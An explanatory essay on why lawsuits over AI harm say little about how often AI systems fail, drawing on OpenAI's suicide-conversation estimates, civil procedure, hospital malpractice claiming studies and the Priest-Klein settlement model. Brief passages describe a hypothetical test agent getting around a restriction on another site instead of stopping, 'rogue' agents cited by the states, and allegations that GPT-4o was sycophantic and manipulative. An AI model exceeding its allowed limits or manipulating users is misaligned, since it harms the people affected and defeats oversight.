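# What lawsuits over AI harm can and cannot tell us about how often AI models fail

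## Failure rates, lawsuits and the steps between them

A lawsuit over AI harm is a civil case in which a person, family or organisation asks a court to hold a company responsible for something an AI system did. People have sued over conversations with chatbots, refused insurance claims and much else. Court files contain names, dates and sometimes a company's internal documents, so safety researchers read them for evidence of how AI systems go wrong. But the files are poor evidence of how often the systems go wrong.

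In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter to take her own life, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). She blames the chatbot's design, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026). Lawyers, reporters and perhaps a jury will closely examine that one user's conversations.

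OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that this came to 1.2 million people a week, based on the more than 800 million weekly users at the time. When nobody sues, hardly anyone outside OpenAI except the users themselves can see how ChatGPT answered.

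### Failures, exposures and rates

A *failure* is an output or action of an AI system that differs from what it should have been, whether or not it hurts anyone. An *exposure* is one occasion when the system could fail, such as a conversation, a decision on an insurance claim or a mile driven. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of exposures. *Harm* is the injury or loss that a failure may cause, such as a death, a lost job, a ruined reputation or an unpaid hospital bill.

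These terms cut the world up differently from the ones in most writing on AI incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident by its effects: it either caused harm (a harm event) or could have caused harm and did not (a near miss). A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose to a user who ignores it has failed, and the episode is a near miss. A chatbot that gets the year of a film wrong has also failed, but few people would call that an incident. Wei and Heim add that, as of July 2025, the field had no agreed definition of the word. (Incident databases, the public catalogues of reported AI harms and near harms, have to manage without one.)

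Experts can also disagree about what the system should have done. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's responses in mental health conversations, any two of them agreed only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. Two careful people could therefore count different numbers of failures in the same logs.

Still, the denominator causes more trouble than the numerator. *The Hunt for Sealed Settlement Agreements*, a law review article on secret settlements, describes a woman who sued the pharmacy chain CVS and whose lawyer searched for earlier cases and found one. CVS pharmacies fill a great many prescriptions, so the article calls a single earlier suit "actually rather encouraging", though it cautions that the lawyer may not have searched well, which makes even the count of one uncertain. A list of cases doesn't show whether there was one suit per thousand prescriptions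 or one per billion.

The public mostly does not know how often AI systems fail. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update cut the rate of responses falling short of its standards in suicide and self-harm conversations by an estimated 65%, but it did not publish the starting rate. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20 bad responses in every 100 to 7, or from 20 in every 100,000 to 7. OpenAI did give absolute figures for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, on which the new model met the standard 91% of the time and its predecessor 77%. But it chose those conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published seven months after the October update, reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide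 and self-harm "improved by 50%" on internal tests, but it also omits the starting level.

Exposures are hard to count too. OpenAI says it has more than a billion active users, including users of its programming tool Codex as well as ChatGPT, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. The company later said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a study by OpenAI's own researchers, who acknowledge in a footnote that someone with two accounts, or someone who clears their browser's cookies, may be counted more than once. User counts also don't measure exposures, since one person may send a single message in a week and another a thousand.

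The failure rate also depends on which messages are counted. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose ChatGPT answered one in 100 of those messages badly and never failed elsewhere. Its failure rate would be one in 100 among messages with signs of suicidal thinking, and one in 200,000 among all messages. Both figures would be correct, so a company and its critics could each cite the one that suited them.

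In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) trace the wider problem to the lack of a standard way to track how people use AI systems and what happens as a result. They borrow the phrase "data vacuum" to describe it. Lawsuits supply some of the missing data, so it helps to know what a lawsuit consists of.

### How a civil suit runs, and what the public can see

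In a civil suit, one party (the plaintiff) asks a court for a remedy against another (the defendant). The remedy is usually money (damages) or an order that the defendant stop doing something (an injunction). A civil suit does not end in a prison sentence. The steps below are those of US federal courts; state courts follow broadly similar ones.

The suit begins with a **complaint**, which describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for relief, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. Anyone with an account on PACER, the federal courts' online records service, can read the complaint and most other filings unless a judge has sealed them. State courts keep their own files under their own rules, and several of the suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side. The plaintiff's lawyers choose which parts of a chat log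 to quote, and nobody has tested their claims at this stage.

The defendant generally has 21 days to answer, and may first file a **motion to dismiss**. U.S. Courts lists the usual arguments: the court has no authority over the case, the plaintiff did not deliver the papers properly, the plaintiff has no standing (no real connection to the harm), or the complaint describes nothing for which the law provides a remedy. For the last argument, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. A judge who lets a case against a chatbot company proceed has therefore not found that the chatbot did anything, and a judge may also dismiss a case without examining the chatbot. The motion, the replies and the ruling are normally public.

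The next step is **discovery**, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data, and witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath. This stage is the most interesting for people who study AI failures because it can reach full conversation logs, test results and internal emails. The public also sees less of it than of any other stage. Federal rules bar the parties from filing most discovery material with the court until they use it in the case or a judge orders them to file it, according to *Filing of Discovery Documents*, a reminder to lawyers from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee.

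An AI company's internal failure statistics could stay confidential even after the company hands them over in a lawsuit. This happened to police records in the Seventh Circuit case *Diane Bond v. Edwin Utreras* (2009). A city gave the plaintiff volumes of records on complaints against its police officers, under a confidentiality order, and the parties settled without filing the records in court. A journalist, Jamie Kalven, asked the court to lift the order, but the appeals court held that he had no standing to ask. Prison Legal News summarised the ruling in *Non-Parties Can’t Get Discovery that was Never Filed with Court*, writing that neither the federal rules nor the First Amendment gives outsiders a right to discovery that stays out of the court's file.

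After discovery, either side may ask for **summary judgment**, a ruling without a trial. The judge grants it if no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favours one side. The written arguments go into the public file, often with excerpts from discovery attached, and in many cases these filings are the best evidence that ever becomes public.

The parties can **settle** at any point, even while a jury is deliberating. They agree on terms, often a payment, and the case ends with no finding about what happened. U.S. Courts notes that the public record often does not show that a case settled, let alone for how much. After the CVS case ended, outsiders knew neither what the chain had paid nor what the plaintiff's lawyer had learned in discovery. Disputes that settle also differ from those that continue, which is the starting point of the Priest-Klein model, a 1984 theory of which disputes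 reach trial. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* reports strong evidence that litigated disputes are not a random sample of all disputes.

A case that hasn't ended by then goes to **trial**, usually in open court. A jury of six to twelve people (or a judge alone, if the parties waive the jury) hears witnesses and sees exhibits. The plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. The jury's decision, called the **verdict**, normally covers whether the defendant is responsible and how much it must pay. The loser can **appeal** to a higher court, which works from the trial record, looks mostly for legal mistakes, and issues a public opinion.

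Very few cases reach trial. Federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*. The share was 4.3% in 1990 and has fallen more or less steadily since, according to U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*. The recent figure is low partly because it includes 162,125 personal injury cases between residents of different states, of which only 115 reached trial. Without them, the share is about 0.6%. Among job discrimination suits under federal civil rights law, it was 1.0%.

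### From exposures to suits

A simple piece of bookkeeping ties the failure rate to the number of suits:

**expected suits = E × (f × h × c + u)**

- *E* is the number of exposures.
- *f* is the failure rate.
- *h* is the chance that a failure causes harm.
- *c* is the *claiming rate*, the share of harms caused by failures that lead to a legal claim. For counting suits, that means a claim somebody files in court.
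- *u* is the rate, per exposure, of suits with no underlying failure. The person may have suffered a real injury with some other cause, or the system may have behaved as it should.

Multiplying *E* by *f* gives the number of failures. Multiplying that by *h* gives the number of harms, and multiplying again by *c* gives the number of suits that result from them. Adding *E* × *u*, the suits with no failure behind them, gives the expected total. "Expected" means the average over many repetitions of the same year; the actual count will vary around that average, by a good deal when the numbers are small. The formula holds because of how its terms divide up the suits, so it makes no prediction until those terms have values.

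In an invented example, System A plans holidays and System B advises people on their medication. Each has 100 million conversations a year and fails in one out of every 10,000.

| | System A (holidays) | System B (medication) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures (*E*) | 100 million | 100 million |
| Failure rate (*f*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a failure causes harm (*h*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
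| Harms | 10 | 500 |
| Claiming rate (*c*) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
| Suits from failures | 1 | 100 |
| Suits with no failure (*E* × *u*) | 1 | 20 |
| Expected suits | 2 | 120 |

System B draws 60 times as many suits as System A, even though the two are equally reliable. Suppose B's makers cut its failure rate to one in 100,000 and nothing else changes. B then has 1,000 failures, which lead to 50 harms and 10 suits, plus the same 20 suits that did not stem from a failure. It fails a tenth as often as A but still faces 15 times as many suits, two thirds of them unfounded. Ranking the two systems by their court records would wrongly make A look more reliable.

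Solving the formula for the failure rate gives *f* = (suits ÷ *E* − *u*) ÷ (*h* × *c*). The number of suits is roughly knowable, and *E* is a company's estimate, but *u*, *h* and *c* have to come from other sources. The dates also have to match, because suits that arrive in one year may concern several models, each with its own *f*, including some the company has already retired. OpenAI measured its 65% improvement against a version of GPT-5 that was only about two months old, and by May 2026 ChatGPT's default was a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant.

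### Which suits bear on failure rates

The formula applies only to suits that start from something a system did on a particular occasion. The clearest cases involve injury or death. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other people's mental health. In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The formula also applies to suits over self-driving car crashes and to defamation suits over damaging claims that a chatbot made up about a real person. It covers suits over a system's decisions too, such as when an insurer's software wrongly denies a patient's care (Gailmard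 and colleagues cite one such case) or a hiring tool discriminates.

Gailmard and colleagues also mention litigation over alleged price-fixing in rental markets. If software helped landlords keep rents high, it may have done what its makers intended. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether what the software "should" do is defined by its makers' wishes or by the law.

Most copyright suits against AI companies concern how a company trained its model, typically whether it could lawfully copy books, pictures or articles, so they are not evidence of how often models fail. Such a suit could go ahead even if the model had never given anyone a bad answer, and doubling the number of conversations would not double the number of suits. The exception is a claim that a model reproduced protected text in its answers, because it concerns an output, and one can at least ask how often that happens.

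## Why most harms never become lawsuits, and some lawsuits have no failure behind them

Court files can't show what share of harmed people make a claim, because they leave out the people who never sued. To measure that share, researchers have to look for harms first and then check which victims made a claim. Nobody appears to have done this for AI systems, but researchers have done it for hospitals, where they can look for harms in medical records.

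### Hospital patients who never claimed

The best-known attempt, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, covered patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened a random sample of about 30,000 files for signs that something had gone wrong. Two doctors then read each flagged file. Working separately, they judged whether medical care, rather than the illness, had injured the patient, and whether that care was negligent, meaning below the local standard for doctors.

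Brennan, Leape and Laird (1991) reported that medical care injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays and that negligence accounted for 27.6% of those injuries. Together, these figures imply a negligent injury in 1.02% of stays, or about one in 100. In the formula for expected suits, this figure is *f* × *h*, the rate of failures that do harm, so it excludes mistakes that hurt nobody.

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched the sample to malpractice claims from across the state. A claim meant a demand for compensation, whether or not the patient later sued. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, 8 had made claims. After weighting the sample to represent all the state's patients, Localio and colleagues estimated that 1.53% of patients with negligent injuries made claims. The 95% confidence interval, 0 to 3.2%, is wide because it rests on only eight patients who claimed.

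Someone who saw only the claims would underestimate negligent injuries about eightfold, since there were 0.13 claims and 1.02 negligent injuries for every 100 stays. (The statewide estimates of 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims give a ratio of 7.6.) Yet only 1.53% of negligent injuries led to a claim, or about one in 65.

The two factors differ because most of the claims matched no negligent injury. If 1.53% of the 27,179 patients injured by negligence filed claims, they made about 416. The other 3,150 or so claims, *E* × *u* in the formula, came from patients whom the reviewers judged not to have been injured by negligence. These claims outnumber those with a negligent injury behind them by more than seven to one, and they make the gap between claims and injuries look smaller. If New York had stopped all of them and changed nothing else, the total would have dropped to about 416,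 and the raw claim count would have understated the injuries 65-fold instead of eightfold.

*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) repeated the New York study with 1992 records from two states where doctors faced about half as many claims, and found much the same results. The comparison was useful because New York might have been a special case, with many lawyers and with malpractice claims and insurance premiums surging in the mid-1980s.

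| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Records reviewed | about 30,000 | 14,700 |
| Patients with negligent injuries | 280 | 161 |
| Those who claimed | 8 | 4 |
| Claiming rate (95% interval) | 1.53% (0 to 3.2%) | 2.5% (0.1 to 4.9%) |
| Negligent injuries per claim of any kind, statewide | 7.6 | 5.1 in Utah, 6.7 in Colorado |
| Claims in the sample with no negligent injury | 39 of 47 | 14 of 18 |

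In the second study, all four claims that followed negligence came from Utah. None of the 109 patients with negligent injuries in Colorado filed a claim, so the exact rates are not very reliable. But both studies found that the great majority of patients injured by negligence did not file claims, and that most of the claims filed involved no negligent injury.

### How far to trust the reviewers

These results depend on doctors' judgments about old paperwork, and one critic thinks the judgments were poor. Anderson, in *An “Epidemic” of Medical Malpractice*, objects that the New York reviewers often disagreed. In 58% of the injuries at least one of the two doctors saw a management error, but only 28% ended up in the negligent category. When a second team reread 318 of the files, it found about the same number of injuries but not the same injuries. (Anderson chaired a malpractice insurer, The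 Doctors Company, which had an obvious interest in the debate.)

The reread weakens some of the figures more than others. If two teams agree on how many patients suffered an injury but not on which ones, the estimate of one negligent injury per 100 stays may still be about right. The claiming rate is less reliable because it depends on matching particular claims to particular injuries. Random mislabelling would count some victims of negligence who claimed as having suffered none, and some patients who had not been negligently injured as victims who never claimed. Both mistakes make claims look less connected to negligence than they were. The true claiming rate could therefore be higher than 1.53%, and the share of unfounded claims lower than the table shows.

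Some evidence supports the reviewers. Studdert and colleagues cite a ten-year follow-up of 46 litigated cases from New York, in which the reviewers' view of negligence closely matched that of the insurers' own experts in all but three. This is reassuring about the patients who sued, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers were right about those who didn't. Anderson's essay calls the reviewers' judgments unreliable, but still relies on them when it suits the argument, to show that most malpractice claims are groundless.

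Anderson also objects that many of the patients who didn't sue had good reason not to. More than half of the injuries healed within a month, and others shortened a dying patient's life by a few hours or days. This matters to a legislator wondering whether there are too few lawsuits, but not to someone counting failures, since the failure happened whether or not a suit was worth the trouble.

People who make unfounded claims are not necessarily dishonest, since patients often can't tell why their treatment turned out badly. In *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting*, Vetrugno, Foti and colleagues (2022) list reasons besides dishonesty why patients of a large Rome hospital might complain, such as a surgical complication nobody had warned them about, hopes that medicine could not meet, or a bad relationship with the doctor.

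Similar mistakes are likely with chatbots. Among the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT every week, some would die by suicide whatever it told them, and some of those would have talked to it beforehand. A grieving family that finds such a conversation may blame the chatbot whether or not its answers made any difference. Nobody yet knows how many chatbot suits are of this kind. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, so there are no verdicts to check the complaints against.

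### What decides whether a harmed person sues

Studdert and colleagues borrow an older description of how a grievance becomes a legal case, in which the victim has to "name" the loss, "blame" someone for it and "claim" compensation. People drop out at every step, and not at random.

Patients with more severe injuries are more likely to claim. In Colorado, 47% of the negligently injured patients who did not claim had only minor disabilities, compared with 18% of the people who did claim. After adjusting for age, income and insurance, the researchers found that the odds of not claiming were 6.3 times as high for someone with a minor disability as for someone with a major one. Even so, most badly hurt patients did not claim. Among patients with significant or major disabilities, the claiming rate was only 3.8%, compared with 2.5% overall.

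Lawyers who take chatbot cases look for grave harm as well. One law firm's recruitment page, *AI Chatbot Lawsuits*, lists suicide, self-harm, delusions and psychosis, violence against friends or family, and the sexual exploitation of minors. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven people whose harm led to a group of suits against OpenAI in November 2025 had died by suicide. If a chatbot upsets a user for a week or talks them into a silly purchase, the incident is unlikely to appear in court records. A collection of suits will therefore make the typical chatbot failure look far more serious than it is.

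The victim also has to know whom to blame. Vetrugno and colleagues describe two patients who left surgery with objects still inside their abdomens. They found out only when surgeons at other hospitals operated on them, and the claims came three and five years after the mistakes. AI's involvement can be even harder to detect. A job applicant who gets a standard rejection letter may not know that software screened the applications, and a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may assume that a person made the decision. Chatbot users know they were talking to AI, but if the user has died, relatives have to find the conversation before they can object to it.

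Some victims never used the AI system themselves. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Families later sued OpenAI, alleging that its monitoring system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for planning gun violence eight months before the attack. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed the first suit, says OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. The families could hardly have brought this complaint without learning about the account, which only OpenAI and the attacker could see.

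The plaintiff must next prove that the system caused the harm. Negligence and wrongful-death claims against chatbot makers will probably depend on this question, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Causation is hard to prove after a suicide, which usually has several possible causes. The National Law Review describes a technical difficulty as well: a plaintiff who alleges a design defect normally identifies the faulty part of the design, but nobody can trace a language model's answer to a particular piece of programming.

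Lawyers can improve their odds by choosing cases in which other explanations for the harm look weak. Tech Justice Law describes the 15-year-old in one of its October 2026 suits as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and adds that police found no family or emotional cause for the death. But chatbots may well do more harm to people who were already ill, whose cases would be weaker. A researcher relying on the complaints could easily conclude that chatbots mostly endanger people with no earlier troubles.

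Most individuals can't afford years of litigation against a technology company, so they need a lawyer who works on contingency, taking a share of the award if the client wins and nothing otherwise. Edelson PC takes its AI cases on these terms. If a lawyer would keep a third of the award, expects to spend $200,000 on the case and sees a 50% chance of winning, the award would have to be at least $1.2 million for the lawyer to break even on average.

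Awards depend heavily on lost earnings, which puts victims with low incomes at a disadvantage. In Colorado the odds of not making a claim were seven times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for those aged 18 to 44, and 3.6 times as high for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, as for the privately insured. Studdert and colleagues suggest that lawyers turn such patients away because they have little income to lose. They acknowledge that other factors, such as less education or a greater reluctance to sue, could explain part of the gap. If the same holds for AI, court records will contain little about how chatbots treat pensioners.

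Many companies' terms of use contain an arbitration clause, which can also keep disputes out of court by requiring the customer to take them to a private arbitrator. Such a case may still count as a legal claim, but it produces no public complaint. The clause generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so a shooting victim's relatives or a state government can sue where a user perhaps could not.

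Finally, the defendant needs to have money. Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Moen. Bankruptcy generally halts suits against a company and leaves its creditors to divide what remains. To protect themselves, plaintiffs often sue richer parties as well. When Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, she also named Google, which objected that it neither made nor distributed the app. Someone harmed by a free model running on a stranger's computer may find nobody worth suing. Lawsuits will therefore overrepresent failures of large companies' products, even if small companies' products are worse.

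### Who has sued over chatbots

The number of chatbot suits has grown quickly. At the start of November 2025, Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that tracks litigation against AI companies, listed one product liability suit against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. Seven more suits on 6 November brought OpenAI's total to eight, according to the blog's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025). By 15 October 2026, OpenAI faced "around 80" suits from private plaintiffs and states, not counting 29 over copyright, according to the blog's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026).

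That is the best current count, but the blog calls it unofficial, and it has at least one discrepancy. It lists Pennsylvania among the states suing OpenAI, but the complaint it links to for Pennsylvania concerns Character.AI. The count also covers more kinds of suit than the 2025 figures did. No count of suits can include claims that companies settle before anyone files. As Moen points out, one plaintiff's notice in the Character.AI litigation refers to a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants". Some of those claimants may never have gone to court.

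The number of suits rose from 8 to about 80 in under a year, far too steeply for growth in use to explain. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by only about half, from 800 million to 1.2 billion. Some of the new suits probably concern older failures, since victims need time to find a lawyer. Much of the rise has to do with who is bringing the cases.

Most of the plaintiffs in these lawsuits are families and injured users, but a few organisations file the suits. Edelson PC brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, for the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The firm says it looks for the next category of AI harm and builds cases before that harm makes the news. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which began by suing social media companies, together filed the seven suits of November 2025. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix,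 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partner firms had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California's state courts before adding four more on 14 October 2026. Many of these suits are now coordinated in a single court proceeding in San Francisco.

State attorneys general began suing more recently. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October eight more states announced suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They cite incidents ranging from encouragement of suicide and dangerous medical advice to tax errors. A state doesn't need a client with a million-dollar loss, so it can bring up failures that no contingency lawyer would take on. But a suit over misleading safety claims doesn't correspond to a single failure, so it is hard to include in a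 count of failures.

The timing of the state suits had a lot to do with Meta's August agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on social media, even though that settlement had no effect on how often ChatGPT fails. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that it "whetted the appetite" of the attorneys general. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes the suits as an extension of the states' scrutiny from social media to AI.

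The 80 or so suits overlap, so they shouldn't be treated as 80 separate pieces of evidence. The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. In April, Edelson PC filed seven suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and in September a Vancouver firm announced 30 more on behalf of people who were at the school (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The total is now 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). If the blog counted each of them, nearly half of the suits against OpenAI come from one attack. Counting the shooting suits as one and the state suits as one would then cut the total from about 80 to fewer than 40.

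The 37 claims may concern a failure by managers rather than software, though the plaintiffs also bring product liability claims. According to the complaints, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the account, a safety team urged the company to tell the police, and its leaders refused.

Suits about different people can overlap as well. The seven complaints of November 2025 all allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Lawyers with a theory about GPT-4o will choose clients whose conversations fit it and describe those conversations in similar terms. When the same lawyers file a dozen complaints about the same flaw, they may have identified it once and then looked for plaintiffs, rather than heard about it independently from a dozen people.

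### Risky conversations and suits

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 give some idea of how many conversations could have led to a lawsuit. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

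These estimates are more than a year old. If the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning has not changed, it would come to 1.8 million people among 1.2 billion weekly users. But it may well have changed, and OpenAI warned at the time that the figures could shift materially as its methods and users changed.

The estimates also include false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. In an invented example, 0.10% of 800 million users are planning suicide, and the detector catches 90% of them, or 720,000 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, or about 480,000 people, the total is about 1.2 million, or 0.15% of users, but two in five of them are not planning suicide. OpenAI has not said how large the real error is.

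The 1.2 million people a week are people who had risky conversations with ChatGPT, and it may have answered nearly all of them well. If it gave a bad answer to one in 100 of them, 12,000 people got one every week; if it gave one to one in 10,000, 120 people did. Some unknown fraction of those people then came to harm, and only some of the 80 suits concern suicide. Comparing 80 suits with 1.2 million people therefore can't show that almost every victim stays silent. So few suits could result from a very safe chatbot, or from a dangerous one whose victims rarely sue.

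The New York researchers could go further because doctors had read the files and judged which patients had been injured by negligence. Doing the same for ChatGPT would mean drawing a random sample of risky conversations, having clinicians judge the answers, and then finding out what happened to the users. OpenAI has done versions of the first two steps. The third is much harder because a chat log usually doesn't include what happened to the user afterward.

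### Failures that have no plaintiff

Some failures could never lead to a lawsuit, however willing people are to sue. Near misses are the clearest example, since no one was harmed. Safety engineers value these cases because the same failure could harm the next user.

Hospitals record near misses in incident reports, which staff write. Vetrugno and colleagues compared the Rome hospital's reports with its malpractice claims to see whether the two followed the same trend. They left out near misses and harmless events, which could not appear among the claims, and counted the remaining cases in each quarter of 2020 and 2021. The number of reports rose while the number of claims fell. The correlation was weak (0.31) and, with only eight quarters of data, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

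Staff sent in 99% of their reports within a week of the event, whereas some claims arrived up to seven years later. By then, Vetrugno and colleagues suggest, the problem behind a claim may no longer exist. But the claims also revealed harms that staff had not reported, including falls in the emergency department and bowel perforations that surgeons regarded as a normal complication. An AI company's internal reports could miss harms in the same way if its engineers come to think of some bad answers as normal.

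Small losses spread over many people rarely lead to lawsuits. If faulty tax advice costs 100,000 users $50 each, the total is $5 million, but no one will hire a lawyer over $50. A class action, in which one suit covers everybody in the same position, can sometimes solve this. In October 2026 a mother and her two children proposed one against OpenAI over its collection of children's data. But somebody still has to notice the pattern, and each user sees only one wrong answer. Some harms that the states allege, such as damage to people's critical thinking, are so vague that it's hard to imagine an individual proving them in court.

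Developers discover some failures themselves. Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets around a restriction on somebody else's website instead of stopping. Many safety researchers worry about agents that ignore their limits, but if the agent does little damage, the website's owner has little to sue over and may never notice what happened.

Even these failures can reach a court indirectly. The states' complaints against OpenAI cite the company's admissions about "rogue" agents in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Iowa has added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Iowa's lawyers could use the incident because OpenAI had disclosed it.

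## Which disputes settle and which go to trial

Suits that reach a verdict usually leave the fullest public record, but only about 0.4% of federal civil cases reach trial. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that tried cases are not a random draw from all disputes, so researchers can't treat them the way a pollster treats a sample of voters. They built a model of which disputes reach a jury.

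A trial costs both sides money, so two parties who agree about the likely verdict can both do better by settling. They go to trial when they disagree enough, and they disagree most when the case is close. *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) illustrates this with a crash on a road with a 30-mile-an-hour limit, where the driver is liable if she was speeding. Each side judges her speed from memory, witnesses and physical evidence, and is usually right to within 5 miles an hour. If she was doing 50, she may think it was 45 and the plaintiff may think it was 55, but both expect her to lose. If she was doing 30, she may think it was 25 and the plaintiff may think it was 35, so each side expects to win.

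### The Priest-Klein model step by step

The model places every dispute at a point on a line and uses these symbols:

- *y* is the position of the dispute. It measures how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law requires, so disputes further to the right are better for the plaintiff.
- *y∗* is the *decision standard*, the line a court applies to the facts. The plaintiff wins if *y* is at or above *y∗* and loses otherwise.
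- *yp* and *yd* are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of *y*. Each equals the true *y* plus an error.
- *σ* is the typical size of those errors. They are independent of each other and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*.
- *Pp* is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win. *Pd* is the defendant's estimate of the same chance.
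- *J* is the sum the defendant must pay if the plaintiff wins.
- *Cp* and *Cd* are what a trial would cost each side, and *C* is their total.
- *Sp* and *Sd* are what it would cost each side to settle, and *S* is their total.

Both sides know the standard, *y∗*, but neither knows exactly where their dispute lies. Each therefore represents the dispute's possible positions with a bell curve centred on its own estimate, and takes the share of the curve to the right of *y∗* as the plaintiff's chance of winning. In symbols, *Pp* = Φ((*yp* − *y∗*)/*σ*) and *Pd* = Φ((*yd* − *y∗*)/*σ*), where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability.

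The plaintiff expects a trial to bring in *PpJ* − *Cp*, so the smallest settlement worth taking is *PpJ* − *Cp* + *Sp*. The defendant expects a trial to cost *PdJ* + *Cd*, so the largest settlement worth paying is *PdJ* + *Cd* − *Sd*. If the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum, no settlement can satisfy both. Rearranging the terms gives the condition for a trial:

**Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J**

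The left side is the gap between the parties' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. The right side is the amount they would save by settling, as a share of the damages. Suppose the damages would be $1 million, and each party's legal costs would be $150,000 for a trial or $25,000 for a settlement. Settling would save the parties $250,000 in total, or 25% of the damages, so they go to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 25 percentage points.

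*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* uses two examples to show how a case's closeness to the legal standard affects whether it goes to trial. In the close case, the plaintiff's estimate of the case's strength exactly equals the standard, so the plaintiff expects a 50% chance of winning. The defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower, which puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The case goes to trial because the gap of 34 percentage points exceeds the threshold of 25. The plaintiff won't accept less than $375,000, and the defendant won't pay more than $285,000.

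In the weak case, both estimates move two standard deviations to the left. The parties are still one standard deviation apart, but the plaintiff now puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 2.2% and the defendant puts it at 0.1%. The gap is about 2 points, so they settle. Both estimates are in the thin tail of the bell curve, where a big difference in position barely changes the probability. The same thing happens at the other end, where both sides are nearly certain that the plaintiff will win.

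With the threshold at 25 points, a dispute that truly lies on the standard has about a 28% chance of reaching trial. The chance is about 20% for a dispute one standard deviation away, 7% at two and 1% at three. Even perfectly balanced disputes usually settle, because a trial requires the plaintiff to rate their own chances of winning much higher than the defendant does, and about half the time the plaintiff rates them lower.

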